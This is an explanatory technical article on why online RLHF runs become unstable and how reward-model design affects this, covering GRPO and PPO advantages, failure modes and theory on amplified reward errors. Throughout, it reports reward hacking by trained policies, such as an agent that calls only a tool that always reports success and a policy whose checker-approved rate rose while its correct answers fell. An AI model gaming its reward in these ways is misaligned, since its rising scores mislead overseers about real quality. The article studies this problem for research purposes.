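# Why online reinforcement learning against a learned reward model becomes unstable, and how the design of the reward model affects it

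## The training loop and the ways a run fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers turned to RLHF because many qualities they want in an assistant, such as tact or a sensible length, are easier to recognise than to state as a rule. The method became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one stage of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text.

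Online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own new answers, often goes wrong. The score only estimates what people would think of an answer. In some runs it climbs for hundreds of steps while the answers get worse; in others the model ends up repeating itself or writing almost nothing. One common explanation is that the reward model is at fault. If so, training should stay stable with a reward model that is more robust (accurate on answers unlike its training data) or better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right). To judge this explanation, readers need to know something about how scores change the model and what researchers mean by "stable".

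### From comparisons to scores

Developers start from a language model that already follows instructions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard one, with roughly 10,000 examples to teach it to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts with compared answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

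A single comparison provides very little information because it records only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, not the reason for the preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer gives a different name, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and only many more comparisons can separate these explanations. If long answers usually win in the data, a reward model can fit the data quite well by rewarding length.

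The usual reward model is itself a language model. Its builders remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in one that produces a single number. Inside, the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and the score r is a weighted sum of that list. To fit the weights, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

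P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model could even score every answer to a cooking question two points too high, and the error would never show up in the comparisons.

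The scores have no upper bound either. Training the reward model minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across the dataset. This loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three points and about 0.00005 when it leads by ten, but it doesn't reach zero at any finite lead. Where people always choose one kind of answer, further training therefore keeps widening the gap. Lambert notes that developers usually make just one pass through the preference data to avoid overfitting, which limits the widening in practice but doesn't cap the score the reward model may later give an unusual response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, cites the unbounded scores as the reason for reshaping rewards before training on them.

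In some newer systems, the reward model writes an assessment before scoring. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The developers run it on every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would require 28 comparisons. The rest of the loop is the same.

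### From scores to updates

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. In one round of training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response did than some baseline, and then updates the policy's weights. The next round starts with the updated policy. A run may have thousands of rounds.

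The goal of all this is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected score of a response y to a prompt x. In the second, π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before the run, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses that the policy writes. A KL divergence of 10 means that the policy gives its own typical response about 22,000 times (e^10) the probability that the reference policy gave it. The coefficient β sets how much the objective subtracts for each unit of divergence. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 10 subtracts one point of score. The scale of the score is arbitrary, so the same β can hold the policy tightly under one reward model and hardly at all under another.

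Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. The penalised objective has an exact optimum, and much of the theory of reward errors builds on that optimum. According to Lambert, however, many developers now turn the penalty off when they train on answers that a program can check, such as those to mathematics problems.

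Each update moves the weights in the direction that makes a response more likely, multiplied by the response's advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction, making the response less likely. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of early RLHF, trains an extra network to predict, at each word, how much reward is still to come. The advantage A is the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction. PPO then maximises

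min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the probability of the text under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and A is positive. Once the text has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, the expression stops growing and the algorithm stops pushing. This restrains what one batch can do. A thousand batches can still carry the policy a long way, and only the KL penalty works against that.

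Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / s,

with μ the group's mean score and s its standard deviation. Take four responses with scores of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The mean is 3.0, the standard deviation about 0.94, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Subtracting the mean disposes of the missing zero point. Dividing by the standard deviation has a less welcome effect. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 produce exactly the same four advantages. In the first group, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the best response a 92% chance of beating the worst; in the second it gives 51%, practically a coin toss. The policy gets an equally strong push both times. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects to GRPO on these lines: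 the standardisation takes no account of how reliable each score is, so it can amplify noise.

### Why it matters that training is online

In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses that the reward model scores, so each policy update changes what the reward model must score in the next round. Ordinary supervised training instead uses a fixed set of examples that the model's outputs don't affect.

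A reward model might overrate numbered lists by half a point. At first, one response in twenty contains a list. Those responses score a little above their group, so they get positive advantages and become more common. Some rounds later, most responses contain a list, and the ones that score above their group have three lists or nested lists. The people who supplied the preference data never saw such responses, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations, but the update uses them like any other scores.

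A policy can produce far more responses than any preference dataset can cover. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, and the early LLaMA models chose among 32,000 tokens at every step. An answer of 200 tokens can therefore take about 10^901 forms. They argue that fitting a flexible network to so little feedback leads to wrong scores on inputs that were absent from training. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a high score tends to go with real quality early in a run. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. They use the standard term "reward hacking" for a policy that gains score this way at the expense of what its designers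 wanted.

A reward model's accuracy can therefore change during a run. Researchers may find that it is excellent on answers from the starting model, but that result may no longer hold at step 500, when the answers look different.

### What failure looks like on a monitor

During a run, developers track the mean score, the KL divergence, the length of the responses, the size of the updates and the entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next words). None of these measures true quality, meaning how well a response does what the designers want, so developers have to estimate it separately with human raters, a benchmark, or a stronger scorer that stands in for human judgement. Researchers call that scorer's output the gold reward.

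The readings below are invented to show how four kinds of failure might appear at steps 0, 300 and 600 of a run. "Win rate" is the share of comparisons in which human raters prefer the policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Failure | Reward model's score | Win rate | KL divergence | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | 1.2, 2.9, 3.8 | 50%, 64%, 41% | 0, 12, 28 | 210, 270, 390 |
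| Collapse | 1.2, 2.6, −4.0 | 50%, 58%, 3% | 0, 15, 140 | 210, 260, 2,048 (the limit) |
| Drift | 1.2, 2.0, 2.1 | 50%, 56%, 55% | 0, 14, 45 | 210, 225, 240 |
| Stagnation | 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 | 50%, 51%, 50% | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 210, 212, 211 |

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score still rises but true quality falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always improves the score but usually improves true quality only at first. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which the gold reward rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score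 was the wrong thing to optimise.

The gap between reward and accuracy can become very wide. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO trained a model against a flawed automatic checker. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The runs were tiny, with 320 sampled responses each, and the checker was not a learned reward model, so the experiment shows how complete the divergence can be but provides little evidence of how fast it would happen in RLHF. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on checkable tasks with one or a few GPUs, describes a slower case in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

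In a collapse, the model's output breaks down, and reward and quality typically fall together. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on training models to resist pressure from users, describes a plain GRPO run in which the reward improved at first while the KL divergence rose steadily. The responses then shrank to nearly the shortest length the settings allowed. Imposing a minimum length was enough to stabilize the next version.

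Scores do not always fall when a run fails, though. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides, with β set to zero. The environment paid a small bonus for each successful step, and one tool for reviewing the slides always reported success. The agent ended up calling only that tool. The reward rose from about −1.0 to about −0.1 over the run, so someone watching only the reward curve would have thought the agent was steadily improving.

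Drift is the policy's growing distance from the reference policy, and so from the kind of response the reward model was trained on. Some drift is unavoidable because the policy has to change to learn. It counts as a failure when the distance keeps growing without further gain, and it often precedes a worse failure. *R³L* (2026) describes a GRPO run on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the reward levelled off near 0.4. The gradient, which sets the size of an update, spiked above 400 around step 190, and the KL divergence passed 10 after step 200. The reward in this run came from the game itself, so an imperfect reward model is evidently not the only cause of instability.

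A run stagnates when it stops making progress. This can happen in a way specific to GRPO. If every response in a group receives the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Verma treats this as a routine hazard with pass-or-fail rewards. A learned reward model rarely gives two different texts the same score, so under RLHF the scores more often match because the responses have become identical.

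One failure can lead to another. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a run in which a 30-billion-parameter model was trained in successive rounds. The internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds, but scores on outside tests fell after the second. At step 20 of the fifth round, a single very large update drastically changed the policy for the worse. From step 21 to step 70 the gradient was close to zero because all four responses in each group were nearly the same, so those steps viewed alone would have looked stable. In this report's terms, the run went from overoptimisation to collapse to stagnation.

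In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well such failures can be told apart from the logs. They deliberately introduced 16 types of fault, including reward hacking, repetition collapse, KL explosion and update freeze, into 768 runs on an arithmetic-style task, and built a system to identify them. Its F1 score for identifying the fault type (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 100% as perfect) was 86% on blatant faults and 42% on subtle ones. Natural failures are probably harder still to identify, because they overlap, whereas the study's faults were introduced one at a time.

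### What researchers measure when they report stability

"Stable" has no agreed definition in this literature, and papers that use the word may have measured quite different things.

Some researchers measure stability by counting the training steps before a run breaks down. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a set of adjustments, including a KL penalty and reshaped scores, increased the number of stable steps from 350 to 950 with its smaller reward model. This count is a direct measurement, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were improving. The developers therefore also tested the best version saved before each collapse on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the longer runs did better.

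Some people treat a steady response length or a low KL divergence as a sign of stability. Both are easy to record, but both can mislead. A very large KL penalty coefficient β will keep length and KL flat throughout training while the policy learns almost nothing. KL also depends on which model the policy is compared with. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* used the model from the previous round as the reference, so its KL values did not include the distance that had built up since the first round. The paper calls KL a poor criterion for deciding when to stop.

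The gap between the reward model's score and a gold reward comes closest to measuring overoptimisation directly. However, it requires a trustworthy gold reward, and in most experiments the gold reward is just a larger reward model that may share some of the smaller one's mistakes. The gap can also stay small while a run collapses, if both scores fall together.

Measurements of the reward model alone, such as its accuracy or calibration on a fixed set of comparisons, are further removed from training but the easiest to obtain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports better calibration, less reward hacking and better final answers, and calibration can be measured without a policy. By themselves, such measurements do not directly show how the reward model affects a training run, because the responses in a fixed set do not change when a policy learns to exploit the scores.

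## Theoretical results on how optimisation amplifies reward errors

Theorists have studied how much harm an error in the reward model can do once a policy is optimised against its scores. Most of their results describe the policy that would result from training to completion against a fixed reward model. These results are therefore more relevant to overoptimisation than to collapse, which happens during training. A few of the papers also include training experiments that check their theorems.

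### The policy that the objective favours

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. For a single prompt, the objective is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses y, minus β times the sum of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)). Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

objective = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

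The product π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximises the objective. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, states the same result and notes that direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from it.

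Z disappears when one compares two responses a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, compares how likely the optimal policy is to produce each of two samples. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce both, but the reward model scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. The ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the score difference divided by β, the weight on the KL penalty, so the size of the effect depends heavily on β.

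For example, a reward model might overrate one response by one point and give every other response the same, correct score. The reference policy writes the overrated response once in 10,000 attempts.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Final probability of the overrated response | KL divergence of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% | 9.2 |

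The error has little effect on the policy at β = 0.2 but dominates it at β = 0.1, because halving β squares the factor by which the error multiplies the overrated response's odds. The KL divergence is a poor indicator of this problem, since it could not exceed log(10,000), or about 9.2, even if the policy wrote only that response.

The same calculation applies to a set of responses that share a feature, such as opening with a compliment to the user. Such a set may be rare under the reference policy and still be easy for training to find, because each sampled member gets a high score and reinforcing it makes the others more likely.

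### Why a low average error is not enough

In this example, the reward model is almost perfect by the usual standard, with an average error of 0.0001 points on the reference policy's responses. On the responses of the optimal policy at β = 0.1, the same reward model has an average error of 0.69 points, nearly 7,000 times as large. Developers who checked 1,000 responses from the reference policy would miss the overrated response nine times out of ten.

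If no reward model score is off by more than ε, the top-scoring response is at most 2ε worse in true quality than the best response. The worst case occurs when the best response scores ε too low and the chosen one ε too high. But nobody can check every possible response to confirm such a limit, and developers measure the average error instead. According to Liu and colleagues, the error that matters is at the response the optimiser picks, and the optimiser tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates.

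*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that collecting more comparisons does not necessarily help, even under assumptions that ought to favour the reward model. It assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that developers fit the weights with the usual loss. The error in the fitted weights then shrinks like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows, but this measure of error gives little weight to features that the comparisons hardly cover. The paper constructs a case with only four possible responses in which the policy that always picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 points of true quality on average, for every n above one.

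A reward model can easily mislead the policy when some answers appear in few comparisons. Suppose people compare answers A and B a thousand times and answer C just once, and C wins its one comparison by luck. The best fit then gives C the highest score the model allows. The reward model still predicts nearly all the data well, but a policy optimised against it picks C.

Zhu and colleagues show that lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly prevents the failure in their example. Their theorem concerns a policy trained without a KL penalty, so it does not apply directly to a standard RLHF run. However, they regard InstructGPT's KL penalty as a rough form of the same protection, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover.

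Reward errors can also persist with unlimited data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers reward models that cannot represent human preferences exactly. The best available fit then depends on which responses people compared. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If all the compared answers have between 50 and 250 words, the best line slopes upward, and more comparisons in that range will not change this. Training then pushes the policy past 300 words, where a downward-sloping line would fit better. The paper concludes that RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited preference data and training.

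### Errors with heavy tails

The results so far involve errors of modest size. If the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, the KL penalty can fail altogether, depending on how quickly higher scores become rarer. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Financial returns are a standard example, while a normal distribution has a light tail.

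Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof assumes that a response grows one token at a time without outside randomness and that the score depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF. The theorem does not require errors to be independent of true quality.

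The proof works by shifting a little probability onto responses with extreme scores. A policy can raise its mean score by about 10 points or more by producing responses that score above some threshold t with probability 10/t. Its KL divergence from the original policy is then roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those responses have become more common. The table shows this divergence for a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and for an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

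| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with a rarer and more extreme hack while adding almost no KL divergence. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm in the KL divergence grows in proportion to the error size t, which cancels the reduction from using the hack less often.

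A tiny KL divergence also means that the policy produces nearly the same text as before. If true quality has a light tail, its average can hardly have changed, so almost all of the rise in score must come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed-form optimum also fails when the error has a heavy tail, because Z is then infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

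The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a billion attempts. Training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples, so an ordinary run would have to reach such a response through intermediate ones that also score well.

The problem remains when a simple cutoff replaces the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of those responses returns to the starting level as the threshold rises. The highest scores then come from the largest errors, so a high score is almost no evidence that a response is good.

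### When errors have light tails

Light-tailed errors do much less harm if they are independent of true quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The optimal policy then raises the mean of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the score rises by four points, but true quality rises by only two. Weakening the penalty here never makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

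They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing dangerous either. A policy that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. These tests used fixed or specially constructed text and involved no training run, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

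Experimenters regularly see overoptimisation, but these findings suggest that real reward models have light tails and that light-tailed errors do not cause overoptimisation if they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality. In their example, the reward model scores responses exactly right unless their true quality is between −1 and 1. Within that range, its errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The very highest scores still come almost entirely from responses in that range with large positive errors, so selecting harder for score cannot lift true quality above 1.

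El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and gap are independent. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, and they give an example of overoptimisation with a heavy-tailed gap. Their light-tail conclusion is slightly at odds with the example of the middling responses, where dependence turns unlimited improvement into a standstill. But quality does not fall in that example, as it does in experiments. Tail behaviour probably explains the worst possible failures better than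 the common ones.

Capping the scores necessarily removes heavy tails, and developers have tried several ways to do it. But a cap would not have helped with the response from the first example, because that reward model was wrong by only one point.

### Penalties that count rare responses more heavily

The KL divergence only lightly penalises making a rare response much more likely, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). In the first example at β = 0.1, the overrated response became about 6,900 times as likely, but the logarithm of 6,900 is only 8.8. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. For the same policy, the χ² divergence is about 4,730, while the KL divergence is 5.7.

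χ² is preferable to KL because it limits how much the average error can change when a policy moves away from the reference policy. This change equals the average of (ratio − 1) · error over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, it cannot exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the error. In the example, √χ² is about 69 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the limit is 0.69 points, which equals the damage done. KL gives no comparable limit, as the heavy-tailed case shows.

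Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan build a guarantee on this idea in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with true quality on the reference policy's responses, and they say reward hacking occurs when the trained policy has lower true quality than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, higher average speed normally correlates with shorter commutes. A policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited.

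With c for the correlation, and with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, their theorem reads:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (score gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)).

The theorem assumes that c is positive and that the policy never produces an output that has zero probability under the reference policy. If c is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, so a score gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A score gain of 0.5 would not guarantee any true gain. Developers who know the correlation can use the theorem to certify an improvement, but it does not guarantee that any policy's score gain will be large enough.

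Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models with a KL or χ² penalty, using a larger reward model as the gold reward. The reference policy's gold reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, a clear case of overoptimisation. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The standard deviation of the χ² runs was only 0.07, so these results support χ² more for its consistency than for its higher reward. The comparison used the coefficient that gave the highest gold reward for each penalty, but developers of a real model would not have a gold reward to guide that choice.

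*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) generalises the approach with Rényi divergences, a family that approaches KL at order 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at order 2. Above order 1, the optimal policy no longer multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score. At order 2, it multiplies the probability by how far the score exceeds a threshold, and drops responses below the threshold. A response ten points above the threshold therefore gets ten times the boost of a response one point above it, compared with about 8,100 times under the KL optimum at β = 1.

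A fixed Rényi budget provably limits the rise in the reward model's score if the chance of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but one whose tail falls like 1/t³ does not. The result rules out runaway inflation of the score, but it doesn't show that the answers get better.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps. Open reward models mostly have light tails, so the researchers created heavy ones by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, though the ranking stays the same. Under the KL penalty, the relationship between score and divergence then became erratic, and a higher score no longer reliably meant a higher gold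 reward. Higher-order penalties gave smoother curves. The experiments measured stability during training, but with heavy tails that the researchers had introduced deliberately.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Besides pushing the policy in the wrong direction, a reward model can fail by barely changing it, because the updates shrink when the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model could rank every response correctly with gaps of only a thousandth of a point.

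*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about "reward variance", the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the starting variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The same bound holds for raising true quality as for raising the reward model's score. The theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens in the usual way, but it assumes scores within a fixed range, exact updates and infinitely small steps.

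For a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable weight for every response, they prove that, from any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while training with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response far above all others. Its ranking of the rest hardly matters, as long as the starting policy sometimes writes the good response. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since the same scores may separate one policy's responses well and another's badly.

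Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. The table gives the properties of four of these reward models and the gold reward, with all five rescaled to a common scale.

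| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

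Training on the compressed gold reward improved true quality, measured by the gold reward, much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of response), and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

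The less accurate models also lost their advantage in longer runs, where their gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which is a problem for developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score.

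In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models. No single reward model was best for all of them. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and its score rose without a matching rise in the gold reward. Higher variance seems to make a policy change faster, but whether the change is an improvement seems to depend on the reward model's accuracy.

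This complicates the case for calibration. If a reward model cannot reliably distinguish between a policy's responses, a well-calibrated one should put the chance of either response winning near 50%, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means nearly equal scores. Calibration would then protect the policy from noise but make learning very slow, and the run might look stable because the policy was barely changing.

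Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up all the scores may not fix a low variance. A training run only estimates its updates from samples, so when the variance is low the estimate may be mostly noise, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise. In their preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the trends. GRPO automatically rescales the scores of every group, which creates a different weakness.

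### How one bad score spreads through a group

GRPO calculates each response's advantage relative to its group, so an error in one score changes every advantage in the group. For example, a reward model might at first score four responses correctly, then wrongly give the last one 20 or, in a more extreme case, 200.

| | First response | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
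| Advantages | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.15 |
| Advantages if the fourth scores 20 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 | +1.68 |
| Advantages if the fourth scores 200 | −0.55 | −0.59 | −0.59 | +1.73 |

With the correct scores, the update makes the first response more likely. If the fourth response is wrongly scored 20, the group's mean rises from 5.25 to 9 and the standard deviation from 1.64 to 6.56. The first response is now below average, so the update makes it slightly less likely, even though its own score is correct. The mediocre fourth response gets the upward push that the first would have received with the correct scores.

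Normalisation limits how large the mistake can be. In a group of n responses no advantage can exceed √(n − 1), which is about 1.73 for a group of four, so a score of 200 gives the bad response barely more advantage than a score of 20. But as the bad response's score grows, the differences between the other three advantages shrink until the update treats the good response almost the same as the other two, and the policy learns almost nothing about which of the three was best.

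With a separate baseline, as in PPO, an erroneous score would change only the advantage of the response that received it. If the baseline had predicted 5.25, the first response would keep its advantage of 2.75 whatever the fourth one scored, but the fourth would get an advantage of 14.75, with nothing to limit it before any later rescaling. GRPO caps the fourth response's advantage, but its score also changes the advantages of the other responses in the group.

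Larger groups are more likely to contain a bad score. If the reward model wildly overestimates 1% of responses, about 4% of groups of four and 15% of groups of sixteen will contain at least one of them. The cap also means that GRPO's objective differs slightly from the one in the heavy-tail theorems, where an enormous score counts in full. An enormous error can still affect the direction of a GRPO update, but the cap limits its effect on the update's size.

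### Where training departs from the theory

How much harm a reward model's errors cause depends on their distribution, which researchers know little about in practice. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores, which are the sum of true quality and error. Separating the two would require knowing the true quality of the responses that optimisation favours, which people have rarely judged. The dependence between error and quality is probably more important than the tails, and it is even harder to measure.

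Real runs also stop long before they reach the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. According to the closed form, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k stages multiply them by exp(k · r/β), the same as a single stage with coefficient β/k. After 1,200 steps, the reward model's score was about what this predicts, but true reward, as measured in the experiment, was significantly higher than in single-stage runs. The two procedures have the same theoretical end point and reached similar scores, so the path that training takes must also affect the quality of the answers.

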